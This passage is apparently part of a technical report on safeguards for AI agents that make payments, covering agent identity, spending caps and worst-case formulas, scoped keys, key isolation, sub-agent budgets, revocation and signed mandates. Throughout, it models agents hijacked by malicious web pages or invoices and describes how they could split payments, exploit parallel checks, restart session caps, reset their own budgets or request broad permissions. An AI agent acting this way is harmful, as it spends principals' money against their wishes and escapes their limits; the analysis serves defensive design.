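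A verified identity could even make a hijacking easier to exploit. Lohe and Allen announce a planned setting that would let agents registered with Visa or Mastercard bypass a site's other bot defences. If a shop switched it on, a hijacked registered agent would face fewer obstacles than an unknown agent.

One argument for counting identity as a constraint is that other controls depend on knowing which agent is acting. If an agent logs in with the customer's password, the bank can't easily stop it without also locking out the customer, but the bank can refuse a key that belongs only to the agent. Shops can use Web Bot Auth to limit or block an agent by its address. And a developer who expects to be held responsible for losses has a reason to build in spending limits.

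This reply is right, I think, but each part of it depends on something beyond the signature:

- Revocation takes time. Cloudflare looks in its cache before it looks in the directory, so an agent that Visa has removed could presumably pass until the cache refreshes.
- Exclusion works only if a new identity is hard to get. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon its address and set up another, and they designed the protocol for honest agents that want recognition. A card network can make it harder to return, provided it checks who is behind each new registration.
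- Liability requires a person or company that can pay, and a law or contract under which they must. A developer's name in a register provides neither.

Identity therefore helps with the fourth condition set out earlier, that somebody can stop or undo a payment. Like a kill switch, it mostly helps stop later payments rather than undo one already made. Some constraints don't need identity. The $50 wallet described earlier limits the loss even if no merchant knows whose agent is paying. A company that offers only a verified identity makes its agent easier to blame and ban, but doesn't yet limit what the agent spends.

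### The same key, a different agent

A shopping agent builds up a good record under one key. Its developer then replaces the model with a cheaper one, changes the standing instructions so that the agent favours shops that pay commission, and finally sells the business, including the keys. The agent's signatures still verify after each change, because the shop's software checks only whether the signer holds the key.

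An agent's identity can stay the same while its keys or owner change. Under Web Bot Auth, an operator can replace its keys but keep the web address, and shops will treat it as the same agent. Replacing keys is sensible security practice, but it means the identity belongs to whoever controls the address. On ERC-8004, the identity is tied to a token, which the owner can transfer. The new owner can rewrite the agent's description, but the ratings stay attached to the token's number, so a buyer can in effect purchase a reputation. *ERC-8004: A Practical Trust Layer for AI Agents* describes one safeguard, which clears the agent's registered payment address on transfer. This stops money from going to the previous owner, but it doesn't protect a client who trusts the old ratings.

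One response is to tie the identity to the software. ERC-8004's validation register can hold attestations from secure hardware, which signs a statement of what code it is running. If the code changes, the statement changes too. But many agents send their text to a model on another company's servers, and an attestation for the agent's own code wouldn't necessarily cover that model. A new identity after every software update would also break the continuity that shops want.

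Whether a change calls for a new identity seems to depend on what each party was relying on. An agent with a new operator should get a new identity, or at least a new registration, because someone else now answers for it. If only the model or standing instructions change, the same operator is still responsible, so the agent can keep its key, but any test results or ratings the old version earned should lapse. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's proposal to renew an agent's certificate when its tools or surroundings change follows the same logic. A principal who asks for headphones one day and a train ticket the next is using the agent normally, so its identity, test results and ratings can all stay in place.

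### What the shop learns about the customer

The more completely an agent identifies itself, the more it can reveal about the person it works for. With the customer's consent, the agent may pass on identifiers that Visa lists, including email addresses, phone numbers, loyalty numbers and payment account references. A payment account reference stays the same when the token changes, so a shop can still recognise the customer. In Lohe and Allen's sample request, the agent is only browsing, but the request is meant to show that it acts for a specific cardholder. Customers could lose the ability to look around a shop without giving a name if shops came to expect every agent to identify itself. On a blockchain the exposure may be worse, because anyone who connects a wallet to its owner can read the wallet's past payments.

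Selective disclosure is a partial answer. A bank or government signs a credential that contains a digital fingerprint of each fact about the holder, mixed with a random number so that nobody can guess the fact from the fingerprint. The holder's wallet reveals only the facts that a shop needs, along with their random numbers. The shop recalculates the fingerprints and checks them against the signed credential. An agent buying wine could prove that its principal is over 18 without giving a name or date of birth. The EU's planned digital identity wallets could be used this way, and McConvey (2026) reports in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce* that FIDO and the European project WE BUILD regard them as a basis for trust in agents.

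If the agent shows the same signed credential everywhere, shops can compare copies and recognize the customer, even when the credential hides the customer's details. To prevent this, the issuer has to supply many single-use copies or use more elaborate cryptography. A shop that ships the wine will need an address in any case.

Privacy also conflicts somewhat with the reasons for wanting identity, since a shop can't ban an agent that looks new on every visit. Treating the four questions separately solves this for most shopping assistants. The operator is a company and can identify itself openly and permanently, while the principal stays anonymous to the shop and the bank keeps the name in case of a dispute. This doesn't work for people who run their own agents, because the operator and the principal are the same person, and a permanent key would link their visits to different shops. They could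 use a different key for each shop, which would let each one recognise and ban the agent, but a ban at one shop wouldn't warn the others.

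## Spending limits: what a cap bounds and what it misses

A spending limit caps the amount that an agent may pay. Enforcing one takes only a number and the ability to refuse payments, which may be why so many products for agent payments offer it. A limit is also the obvious way to bound the principal's loss, but the size of that bound depends on the kind of cap. A limit of $100 a day, for example, can allow a loss much larger than $100 if nobody notices the problem for several days.

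### Four kinds of cap

- A per-transaction cap limits each payment. An agent with a $50 cap can't pay $51, but it can pay $50 as often as it likes.
- A calendar cap limits the total in a fixed period, such as a day or a month, and resets when the next period begins. An agent with $100 a day can pay $100 at 11.59 p.m. and another $100 two minutes later.
- A rolling cap limits the total in any stretch of a given length, such as the last 24 hours. An agent that pays $100 at 11.59 p.m. must then wait until the same time the next day.
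- A total cap, or budget, limits everything the agent will ever spend, and it never resets.

The $50 wallet described earlier limits total spending, but a wallet that refills automatically from a bank account does not. Fireblocks tells customers that its x402 agent has no spending limit in its code, so any cap has to come from the wallet's balance or rules that Fireblocks enforces outside the agent.

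### The worst case

Suppose an agent starts spending as fast as its limits allow, because of a bug or because someone has hijacked it. Let B be its total budget, W its cap per period, T the length of the period, and H the time until someone stops it. With a rolling cap, the agent can spend at most

$$\min\left(B,\; W \times \left\lceil \frac{H}{T} \right\rceil\right)$$

and with a calendar cap at most

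$$\min\left(B,\; W \times \left(\left\lceil \frac{H}{T} \right\rceil + 1\right)\right)$$

The half-brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The rolling formula works because that many stretches, none longer than T, cover the time H, and the agent can spend at most W in each. The calendar formula adds one more period because the agent may start just before a reset. For example, if a daily cap resets at midnight, the agent can spend two days' allowances within a few minutes.

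Suppose a company has three agents, each with a cap of $100 a day. All three go wrong at 8 p.m. on Friday, and nobody notices until 8 a.m. on Monday, 60 hours later. With rolling caps, each agent can spend $100 on Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings, for a total of $900. With calendar caps, each can spend $100 on each of the four dates from Friday to Monday, for a total of $1,200. If the three agents share a budget of $500, they can't spend more than that with either kind of cap. Sharing a budget matters just as much when an agent creates helpers to do part of its work, because a separate allowance for each helper multiplies the total they can spend.

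The principal can choose B, W and T in advance, but H depends on when somebody checks. Alerts may shorten H. An expiry date on the agent's permission limits H even if nobody checks, and a small enough total budget makes H irrelevant.

A shorter period limits spending more tightly, but it can also block large legitimate purchases. A rolling cap of $100 a day allows the same average spending as $3,000 per 30 days, but over the 60 hours the daily cap limits one agent to $300, while the monthly cap allows the full $3,000. The daily cap also stops an agent that is booking a family trip from buying a $900 flight. Principals who make a few large purchases will probably need a longer period and have to accept a looser bound.

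All these figures assume that the wallet counts correctly when several payments arrive at once. InfoQ's *Cloudflare Wallets Arrives Late to x402* points out that agents act in parallel, so a wallet may check several payments against an allowance that none of them has yet reduced. Suppose an agent with a $100 daily cap and a $20 cap per payment has already spent $80, then submits five $20 payments at once. Each fits within the remaining $20, so if the wallet checks all five before recording any, the day's total reaches $180. With a period cap of W, a per-payment cap of P and k simultaneous payments, spending can reach W + (k − 1) × P. The usual remedy is to reserve the money in the same step as the check, so that the next check uses the reduced balance.

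### Buying data a few cents at a time

The same formulas apply to an agent that buys data at five cents a call, but the per-transaction cap does very little. In the weekend example, $900 would pay for 18,000 calls, none of which would look unusual on its own. Transaction fees don't discourage repetition either. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) notes that processing a payment on a blockchain such as Coinbase's Base can cost less than a cent.

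Coinbase for Agents lets an agent buy market data and research through x402 with the user's USDC. Coinbase documents a cap of 5 USDC per payment, which the agent can lower for a particular request. The cap doesn't limit total spending per day or per session. At one maximum-size payment a minute, an agent could spend $300 an hour, or $18,000 over the 60 hours, if the balance were large enough and no other account control stopped it. The real risk is probably much smaller, since the agent can buy only from a curated list of providers. Coinbase suggests prompting the agent to spend no more than 1 USDC in total, but warns in its documentation that its servers don't enforce such instructions.

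Another Coinbase product, Agentic Wallet, does cap spending per session as well as per call. Coinbase says the user sets both caps and the agent can't change them. But a session isn't a fixed length of time, so the most an agent can spend depends on what starts a new session. If the agent can start one, it can restart the count toward the session cap at any time.

An x402 buyer pays before seeing the data, so some of the money may also buy nothing. When a request times out, the agent may not know whether it has paid. Coinbase tells it to retry with the same payment identifier, because a new one can reserve the money a second time. An agent that keeps retrying a broken service could use up its whole allowance without breaking a rule.

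Even so, a small total budget suits this case well. Will Papper, a director of product at Cloudflare, gives the example of an agent with $10 to try out data services that cost a few cents each. Papper argues in *Announcing Cloudflare Wallets* that such a limit gives the agent more freedom, because its owner has less reason to watch it. That seems right for purchases this cheap, since $10 buys 200 calls at five cents each and most owners could afford to lose all of it. Thoughtworks likewise recommends that companies start with metered data or computing within a fixed budget.

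### Permitted payments that add up

A cap limits the money that leaves the wallet, but not what the agent has committed to pay later. One agent from the weekend example has a rolling cap of $100 a day, and so a worst case of $300. If it subscribes to a different service on each of the three evenings, each at $90 a month with a minimum term of 12 months, it will have paid only $270 by Monday. But if the contracts bind its principal, they will cost $3,240 over the year.

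The wallet may be able to decline later subscription charges. Wirex (2026) advertises this feature for Navoka, an agent with its own bank account and card that launched by invitation in November. Navoka checks each card payment against the user's limits and can decline a charge for a subscription the user no longer wants. Declining the charge keeps the money in the account but doesn't necessarily end the contract, so the merchant may still have a claim.

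Other commitments never appear as a charge. Thoughtworks lists exclusivity, data access and the cost of switching suppliers among the things a company would have to track alongside its agents' spending. An agent that stores a company's files with the cheapest provider each day may never pay more than a dollar at a time, but after a year, moving the files elsewhere could cost more than all those payments combined.

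InfoQ describes the usual controls as "a budget rather than a policy", because each compares the current payment with a fixed limit and none relates one payment to another. It gives three rules that companies tend to want instead:

- The agent may pay only a vendor that it has already checked against an approved catalogue.
- It may not pay two vendors for the same thing within an hour.
- It must get approval before its first purchase from a new merchant.

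A program with a record of past payments could easily enforce the third rule. The second is harder to enforce because somebody has to decide whether two data feeds with different names are the same.

Zhang and colleagues call the general problem "misuse under valid authorization". The simplest form is splitting. An agent that can't pay $400 at once may pay $80 five times, and splitting can also keep each payment below the amount that requires human approval. A rolling cap catches this if all five payments fall within its period and together exceed the limit. It doesn't catch a supplier that bills a little every day for something the company doesn't need. Thoughtworks observes that an attacker has no reason to breach a limit if a series of small purchases has the same result.

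A company could add a cap for each supplier, for example 40% of a month's spending. This would catch some cases of dependence, if the supplier doesn't bill under several names. It would miss a supplier that costs very little but is hard to replace.

### A cap on trades is not a cap on losses

When an agent trades, its principal's loss depends on what happens to prices afterwards. A cap on trade size slows the agent in building a position, but doesn't limit how much that position can lose. Suppose an agent is allowed to trade $100 a day and buys $100 of the same token every day for 60 days. If the price stays the same, it ends up with $6,000 of the token. If the price then halves overnight, the principal loses $3,000, even if the agent makes no trade that day.

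Futures are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now, and losses on them can exceed the size of the order. If an agent sells a $100 contract and the price triples, its principal loses $200. An exchange normally closes such a position when the deposit behind it runs low, but the price can jump first.

On 11 November 2026, Coinbase introduced a set of limits called Agent Controls for this kind of trading. The Paypers describes three that are available:

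1. A maximum trade size, set in dollars, which applies to each order.
2. A 24-hour volume limit, which applies to the agent's orders together.
3. Auto-stop, which halts the agent's trading once the portfolio has lost a chosen percentage, such as 5%.

Coinbase also mentions choosing which products an agent may trade, but The Paypers reports that this control hasn't launched.

Coinbase enforces the limits on its servers, and the user changes them through a login that the agent can't use. According to the documentation, orders have no caps unless the user sets them. Coinbase values an order when the agent submits it, without fees, so a market order can cost more than the cap. Orders that close an existing position are exempt from the size and volume limits, presumably because blocking them could keep the user from getting out of a losing trade.

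The agent also can't withdraw money from the account, apart from the small x402 payments, so a hijacker can't tell it to send the balance away. But the agent can trade more than 900 pairs of assets. A hijacker might get it to buy a thinly traded token at an inflated price from the hijacker's own account, in orders that each stay within the size limit.

Only auto-stop responds to losses, and it can do so too late. If a $10,000 portfolio consists entirely of one token and the threshold is 5%, the stop should trigger at $9,500. But if bad news makes the price fall by 30% at once, the portfolio is already down to $7,000 when trading halts. PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026) quotes the company as promising that the agent "stops placing trades" until the user turns trading back on, but the company doesn't promise to sell what the agent has already bought.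 If the price falls by another 20% while the user is asleep, the portfolio is worth $5,600, which is 44% less than at the start.

A percentage can also be the wrong measure. Suppose someone gives an agent access to their main portfolio, worth $50,000, and expects it to trade with about $1,000. The agent can lose the whole $1,000 without triggering the stop, because that is only 2% of the portfolio. A general market fall, however, could stop an agent that has done nothing wrong.

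The isolated portfolio mentioned earlier gives a firmer bound. Coinbase advises users to fund it with only what they are willing to risk, and an agent that buys tokens outright can't lose more than the portfolio contains. However, isolated portfolios don't support futures, where losses can exceed the value of the order. US futures are available only in the user's default portfolio, so this bound doesn't apply to them.

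When Coinbase launched the service in June, it compared the planned limits to giving the agent a gift card instead of a bank account. The comparison fits the isolated portfolio. It fits the 24-hour volume limit less well, because that allowance renews every day.

### Cloudflare Wallets and Cashfree Wallet

Two other products, one from Cloudflare and one from the Indian payments company Cashfree, put a prepaid balance between the agent and its principal's bank account. They differ in the limits they offer and in how much of each product exists.

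| | Cloudflare Wallets | Cashfree Wallet |
|---|---|---|
| Source of money | Stablecoins, including ones bought by bank transfer | Top-ups by card, net banking or UPI, India's instant payment system |
| Limits | An allowance, a maximum payment and a list of approved merchants | A budget, the payment amount, the number of payments and an expiry time |
| Who can receive payments | Sellers of data, content and software services that accept x402 | Verified billers and merchants on Cashfree's network |
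| Live | Reserving a name for the wallet | Bill payments, with access in phases |
| Planned | Funding, payments and alerts about unusual spending | Travel, food, groceries and online shopping |

Cloudflare announced its wallets in the summer of 2026, but in August it said that a reserved name didn't yet let anyone send, receive or hold funds (Cloudflare, 2026). Its service that lets sellers charge agents was further along. *Cloudflare just announced a tool that lets businesses charge AI agents* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the service was still in a closed beta for eligible US buyers and sellers at the end of September. Cashfree launched its wallet on 24 November, and agents can use it only to pay bills for now, according to *Cashfree launches wallet that lets AI agents make payments for users* (Kawale, 2026). The company told CIOL that it planned to add the other categories before the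 end of the year (*Cashfree Launches Wallet for AI Payments*).

In Cloudflare's design, the owner keeps an Account Wallet and creates a Virtual Wallet for each agent. Fortune (2026) describes the spending limits and the merchant list as optional, so an agent with a Virtual Wallet may have no cap. Papper suggests giving every employee $100 a week for AI services. If ten employees have wallets with that limit and the Account Wallet holds $600, together they can't spend more than $600 until someone adds money, although their weekly limits add up to $1,000.

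An employee who reaches the limit can ask a person to raise it. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare gives AI agents wallets with built-in spending controls* adds that Cloudflare plans to notify administrators of unusual spending. This could shorten H if somebody reads the notification. That is important because the allowance resets every week, so an agent that nobody is watching can keep spending until the Account Wallet is empty.

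Cashfree ties its limits to a task. According to The Paypers, the user approves how much the agent can spend, how many payments it can make and how long the permission lasts, and receives an alert for each payment. For example, a user could allow one payment of up to 3,000 rupees for an electricity bill, valid for a week. The agent can spend at most 3,000 rupees under that permission, whether or not the user reads the alerts. This limits spending more tightly than a weekly allowance, but the user has to approve a new permission for the next task.

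The number of payments matters as much as the amount. An agent permitted to make three payments might pay one bill three times, which a limit of one payment would prevent. When CIOL asked about unintended and duplicate payments, Cashfree's co-founder Reeju Datta pointed to the wallet balance, the user's rules and the restriction to verified merchants, and said that users could complain to the company's support team. These limits keep a duplicate payment small, but restricting the agent to verified merchants doesn't stop it from paying the same electricity company twice.

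## Scoped keys: credentials that permit only some payments

A scoped key is a credential that works only for stated actions, payees, amounts or times. The bank, card issuer or blockchain program that controls the money rejects any other payment. A scoped key can therefore restrict whom an agent pays as well as how much, while a spending limit restricts only the amount.

An agent with an unscoped credential has roughly the same power over the account as its principal. An agent that holds the private key of an ordinary Ethereum account can send the whole balance to anyone. An agent that has a card's number, expiry date and security code can try to pay any online shop, up to the credit limit.

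### Cards and bank permissions

A virtual card is an extra card number that draws on an existing account. The issuer may let the customer set a spending limit and an expiry date, or restrict the number to one shop, and can cancel it without replacing the main card. A company might give its purchasing agent a virtual card that works only at one office supplier, up to $200 a month. A thief who copied the number could spend only within the same limits.

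Card networks can also tie a payment token to one shop and decline it if a different shop tries to charge it. Shops already store customers' cards this way, because a token stolen from one shop's database is useless at another. An agent would need a separate token for each shop, which suits a weekly grocery order better than a search for the cheapest headphones.

For bank accounts, the nearest equivalent is OAuth, the standard behind the screens where a user decides whether one app may use an account held with another company. If the user agrees, the account provider gives the app an access token to use instead of a password. OAuth permissions have traditionally been broad, such as read access to a profile. *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023), published as RFC 9396, sets out a way to make them much narrower. Its running example is a permission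 to transfer €123.50 to Merchant A at a specified bank account.

The user sees these details before consenting. The provider's authorisation server attaches them to the access token, and the payment service enforces them when the app tries to pay. A hijacked agent can't use this token to send €500 or pay somebody else. The server also has to reject any request containing a field it doesn't recognise. This is sensible because ignoring an unfamiliar field could mean ignoring a limit the user was relying on.

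RFC 9396 leaves each bank or service to define its own kinds of permission. According to Zehavi (2026), it provides no standard way to describe them, so apps depend on private agreements to learn what to send. Zehavi's draft, *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, would let apps look this up automatically. Until something like it is in use, an agent that works with five banks may need five versions of the same permission.

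### One payment with a session key

On a blockchain, a program can do the bank's part. *Account Abstraction using alt mempool* (Buterin, Weiss and colleagues, 2021) proposes ERC-4337, a standard for programmable wallets. These wallets can accept a session key, a temporary key with fewer powers than the owner's.

Two draft proposals from May 2024 cover how an agent gets and uses these powers. ERC-7715, *Request Permissions from Wallets* (Isailovic, Rein and colleagues, 2024), lets an app or agent ask the owner's wallet for a permission. TokenPocket's *Request Execution Permissions* describes one wallet that already accepts such requests from agents. ERC-7710, *Smart Contract Delegation* (McPeck, Finlay and colleagues, 2024), covers how the permission is then used. A program called a Delegation Manager checks the permission and calls the owner's account to make the payment. In MetaMask's version,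 other programs called caveat enforcers check the individual restrictions.

Suppose a research firm has 2,000 USDC in such an account. The owner lets an agent pay one data seller up to 10 USDC in total over seven days. By the third day, the agent has spent 5 USDC and tries to pay the seller another 2. An hour later, a malicious web page causes it to try to send 2 USDC to a stranger.

| Check | 2 USDC to the data seller | 2 USDC to the stranger |
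|---|---|---|
| Signature: did the agent's key sign this request, and did the owner sign the permission? | Yes | Yes |
| Expiry: is it still within the seven days? | Yes | Yes |
| Payee: is the recipient the data seller? | Yes | No, so the request fails |
| Function: does the request make a transfer, rather than something else? | Yes | Not reached |
| Amount: will total spending stay within 10 USDC? | Yes, it will be 7 | Not reached |
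| Execution | The firm's account sends 2 USDC | No USDC leaves the account |

The order of the middle checks can vary, but the payment must pass all of them. If the agent uses its own ERC-4337 account, it first signs a message called a user operation. A service called a bundler submits this message to a shared program, the entry point, which calls the agent's account to verify the signature. If the signature is valid, the entry point runs the request, which calls the Delegation Manager. The signature covers a number that prevents anyone from submitting the same message twice. It should also cover the blockchain's identity, so that nobody can reuse the signature on another blockchain.

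The remaining checks take place in the same transaction as the payment, so if one fails, the blockchain undoes whatever the request has done so far. An agent can also send several payments as a batch, and ERC-7710 requires that either all of them go through or none does. But Buterin and colleagues note that a failed operation still incurs the network's fee, so a hijacked agent could waste some money on payments that the account refuses. This is one reason to simulate a request before submitting it, as ERC-7710 recommends. Some failures show up earlier. For example, an account can specify a period of validity, and Ethereum's list of error codes for bundlers includes one for requests outside that period.

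The payee check is easy to get wrong. To pay in USDC, an account contacts the USDC program and calls its transfer function with the recipient and the amount. The address it contacts is therefore USDC's, not the seller's. MetaMask has separate restrictions for the addresses an agent may contact and the functions it may call. An owner who allows only USDC's address and the transfer function still lets the agent pay anyone. To stop the payment to the stranger, the owner also has to restrict the data sent with the call, another option listed in MetaMask's *Types*.

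### Where to keep the key

The firm's restrictions would do little to limit an agent that could find the owner's key on the same computer. Companies that sell wallets for agents therefore also try, in various ways, to keep powerful keys away from the agent.

Reppel and Nickerson (2026) say in *Introducing Agentic Wallets* that private keys stay in Coinbase's infrastructure and never reach the agent's prompt or model. The wallets use trusted execution environments, which are sealed-off parts of a processor that other software on the same machine should not be able to read. Coinbase's *Introducing CDP Wallets (now in Beta)* makes the stronger claim that even Coinbase never sees the unencrypted keys.

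If this is right, a thief who takes over the agent can't copy the key, but can still ask the wallet to use it. The documentation for Base, Coinbase's blockchain, describes a tool that lets the agent send USDC to an Ethereum address or a readable name. Coinbase's spending limits cap these payments, and its screening may stop some of them, but neither establishes that the principal wanted to pay that recipient. The principal also has to trust the maker of the hardware, and trust Coinbase to run the code it describes and keep the service available. According to Base's documentation, the agent signs in with a one-time code sent by email, so an agent that can read its principal's inbox could presumably fetch the code.

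Cobo, a company that provides infrastructure for digital assets, splits the key instead. Its wallet uses multi-party computation, in which several parties each hold part of the key and produce a signature together without assembling the whole. MPost's *Cobo Introduces AI-Focused Agentic Wallet To Enable Secure Autonomous Blockchain Transactions* relays the company's claim that no single compromised part can start a transfer. The user has to trust that the parties won't collude and that at least one checks each payment before helping to sign it. If they all sign automatically whenever the agent asks, splitting the key prevents its theft but doesn't stop a hijacked agent from spending money.

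Cobo uses what it calls Pacts for those checks. A Pact states what an agent may do for one task and expires when the task is complete. According to Cobo's manual, the owner approves Pacts in a phone app and can later pause or revoke the agent's access. The wallet also has a mode in which the user co-authorises transactions and another for frequent, low-risk transactions. In the second mode, the user depends on Cobo's systems to enforce the Pact.

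Circle also splits the key into two parts, both of which are needed for every signature. Circle says that the agent never sees either part and that Circle can't move money without the user's authorisation. But whoever controls one of the parts can block a payment by refusing to sign.

MoonPay, a cryptocurrency payments company, has proposed an open standard that isolates the signing process from the agent, much like the design Philips prefers. Users don't have to trust a remote company with the key, but they still have to trust the machine, including its operating system, anyone with administrator access, and the wallet program, which could implement the standard badly.

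Isolation is harder to get right than it sounds. Wang (2026), in *AESP*, a proposal for agent payments with open-source code, sets out several conditions for it:

- The isolated program must read the amount and payee from the payment itself. If it relied on the agent's description, a hijacked agent could describe a $5,000 transfer as a $5 one.
- It must never sign data that it can't interpret. AESP sends such requests to a person.
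- The rules, the running totals and the record of frozen agents must be stored somewhere the agent can't write. Otherwise the agent could reset its own budget.

Wang is frank that if the agent can reach the signing function directly, the guarantee is void.

None of these designs removes the need to protect the agent's login. MetaMask's agent wallet can keep keys on a server, but it stores session data in a file on the user's computer. The file's restricted permissions should keep out other people who use the computer, but may not keep out the agent, which often runs under the user's account.

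### Agents that hire agents

An agent may create sub-agents for parts of a large task, and the possible loss multiplies if each has a separate allowance. Wang proposes that permissions may only shrink as they pass down, and that a sub-agent's budget must come out of its parent's.

Let P be the set of payments that the parent may make and B its budget. Let $P_i$ be the payments allowed to sub-agent i, $r_i$ the amount reserved for it, and s what the parent spends itself. The rules then amount to

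$$P_i \subseteq P \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad s + \sum_i r_i \le B$$

Suppose a travel agent has $1,000 for a family trip. It reserves $600 for a sub-agent that books flights and $300 for one that books hotels, which leaves $100. If it then tries to reserve $200 for a third sub-agent to hire a car, the wallet rejects the request. The family can't lose more than $1,000, however the sub-agents behave.

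Reserving money in advance makes the budget less flexible. If the flights cost $500 and the only decent hotel costs $350, the hotel booking fails even though the $850 total is within the trip's budget. A shared budget would allow the booking, but then a faulty flight agent could spend the money needed for the hotel.

AESP permits at most five levels of delegation by default. It also keeps a person involved by requiring the principal to sign each sub-agent's certificate and rules. A sub-agent's request to act outside its rules goes to the principal, and the parent agent can't approve it. This closes a loophole, but the principal has to read 20 sets of rules if an agent requests 20 sub-agents.

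Checking that permissions shrink also requires a way to compare them. Amounts and lists of addresses are simple to compare. OAuth permissions are harder because, as Lodderstedt and colleagues note, there is no standard method for comparing two arbitrary permissions. Permission to write may include permission to read in one service but not in another. A program that compared only the words could refuse a harmless sub-agent or, worse, approve one with more power than its parent.

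A sub-agent with a small permission may still influence how its parent uses a larger one. Suppose a helper can read invoices but can't pay them. If a malicious invoice hijacks the helper, the helper can report that a supplier's bill for $4,000 is genuine, and the parent may pay it with its own authority, even though every permission in the chain was narrowed correctly. Wang acknowledges a related gap in AESP, which checks each agent separately and doesn't detect agents that collude.

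### Revocation takes time

An owner who notices something wrong can cancel the agent's key with a command in ERC-7715. How soon the payments stop depends on where the system checks the permission.

With OAuth, the payment service can read the permission from the token or check it with the authorisation server. If it only reads the token, it may keep accepting a cancelled permission until the token expires, which is an hour after issue in one of Lodderstedt and colleagues' examples. Checking with the server each time lets the service learn of a cancellation almost at once.

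Stablecoin Insider's *How to Revoke an AI Agent's Access to USDC* explains that Circle's command-line wallet tool has no single switch to disable an agent. Logging out only clears the credentials stored on that computer, and sessions last seven days, so the owner has to log out on every machine that ran the tool. The guide recommends tightening or closing the wallet's transfer rules before ending the session, which makes sense because a copied session is less useful once the rules block payments. For Coinbase's developer wallets, it tells owners to revoke the spending permission on the blockchain and wait until the permission's status shows that it has been revoked.

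Even a revocation that takes effect immediately doesn't stop every payment. In AESP, freezing an agent stops new signatures, but it doesn't affect transactions the wallet has already signed and released, money already in escrow, or allowances already granted on the blockchain. The owner has to cancel those allowances separately, and until then whoever holds one may be able to keep drawing money.

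A narrow permission, like any small total budget, reduces the loss from slow revocation. The research firm can lose at most the 3 USDC its agent has left, even if revoking the permission takes all week.

Revoking a key can also stop an honest agent halfway through a task. ERC-7710 warns that a permission may become invalid between a successful simulation of a payment and the payment itself. An agent that has paid for a flight might then be unable to pay for the hotel, so a principal who revokes a key may have to sort out the unfinished purchases.

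### Permissions that are too broad

Broad permissions interrupt people less often, which gives them a reason to grant an agent more than it needs. Ethereum's ERC-7715 presents repeated approvals as a problem to solve, but warns that malicious apps could pose as legitimate ones and trick users into granting broad permissions. It requires wallets to display permissions clearly and enforce them correctly, and acknowledges that users ultimately have to trust their wallet to do so.

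A permission can also be broader than its owner realises:

- Restrictions may be optional. Dynamic, which provides wallets for apps, describes a spending cap as an optional addition to an ERC-7710 permission. Without any restrictions, the agent may be able to do whatever the owner's account can.
- Fields can multiply. If one OAuth request lists "read" and "write" alongside "contacts" and "photos", it asks for all four combinations. An app that only needs to read contacts and change photos has to make two separate entries.
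- Adding a strict rule may not tighten anything. AESP approves a payment if any one of the agent's policies allows it. If an agent has a $5,000 policy for emergencies, adding a $100 policy for the same payees leaves it free to spend $5,000.
- Amounts may be in unfamiliar units. MetaMask, in a preview of its documentation, describes an example permission as 10 USDC, but the code sets the maximum to 10,000 units. If the token has USDC's usual six decimal places, that is one cent. This error is on the safe side, but a similar slip in the other direction would allow a thousand times too much.

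ERC-7715 also allows the wallet to grant different values from those the agent requested. In the proposal's sample exchange, the agent requests a fixed allowance with an expiry date and doesn't permit adjustments. The sample response grants an allowance 65,536 times as large and omits the expiry date. This is probably a mistake in the documentation (both sums are tiny). Because the values can differ, software that reports an agent's limits to its owner should read them from the response.

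Wallet makers can reduce these risks with careful defaults. Cobo's Pacts are a reasonable attempt, since a permission for one task is easier to read than a permanent one and expires without anyone having to remember to revoke it. But according to Cobo's manual, the agent proposes a Pact when it wants to take on a new task. A hijacked agent might propose one that is too broad, and the owner would have to catch that when reading it.

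### A payee is not a purpose

Suppose the research firm has avoided all of these mistakes, so its agent can pay only the right seller, only through the transfer function, and only within the limits. The agent could still spend 2 USDC on shipping data for the wrong port. The payment would pass every check in the table, because the blockchain account has no information about which port the firm needs data on.

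Restricting a payment token to one payee leaves more room for unwanted purchases when that payee sells many things. An agent with a token tied to a supermarket can buy vegetables, but also gift cards, which a thief can resell or spend elsewhere. If the payee is a large online marketplace, the restriction excludes very few products. Naming the payee works best when the payee sells only one thing, as an electricity company does.

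Adding a description to the permission has limited value. Lodderstedt and colleagues' example has a free-text field for the payment reference. A bank can check that the reference on the payment matches the one in the permission, but it can't tell from this whether the invoice is genuine or the goods were what the customer wanted.

AESP has the same limitation, because none of its eight checks concerns the reason for a payment. They cover the size of the payment, the time of day, the recipient's address, the blockchain, the function, whether this is the agent's first payment under the policy, the remaining balance and the budget. Once one payment under a policy has succeeded, the first-payment check no longer triggers a review, even when a later payment goes to a new recipient.

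Wang hypothesises that the eight checks will automatically block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while blocking or escalating at most 5% of legitimate ones, but hasn't yet reported results. The planned test would show little about whether the checks can judge a payment's purpose. About 950 of the test's 1,000 unauthorised requests break at least one of the conditions that the program checks, so the program could reach 90% by applying its rules correctly, without recognising any misguided purchases. The other 50 or so comply with each rule but form a suspicious pattern, such as using up the daily allowance within minutes. Neither group includes one-off payments to an approved seller for the wrong goods.

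A signed mandate can record more of what the principal asked for than a scoped key can, and the program that enforces the key can block a payment unless the agent presents a valid mandate.

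## Signed instructions, and purchases that obey them but are wrong

A mandate is a digitally signed record of what a principal has authorised an agent to buy or pay. The agent sends the mandate with the order, so a shop that has never dealt with the principal can check the purchase against the principal's conditions. Google announced one such format, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance has since taken over its development.

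### Five roles and two mandates

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* divides a purchase among five roles:

- The shopping agent finds the goods, fills the basket and places the order.
- The trusted surface is a screen, for example in a wallet app, where the user reads a mandate and approves it.
- The credential provider supplies the means of payment, such as a card token.
- The merchant sells the goods.
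- The merchant payment processor collects the money for the merchant.

One company may play several or all of these roles. Only the trusted surface must avoid language models entirely. The merchant, the processor and the credential provider may use them, but ordinary code must carry out every check on a mandate. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, and it treats every agent, including the user's own, as a potential attacker.

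There are two types of mandate. A checkout mandate covers what the agent may buy, and the agent shows it to the merchant. A payment mandate covers the amount, the payee and the card or account, and the agent shows it to the credential provider, the processor and, where there is one, the card network. A hash links the two. It is a short code computed from the merchant's signed description of the basket, so it no longer matches if anyone changes the basket.

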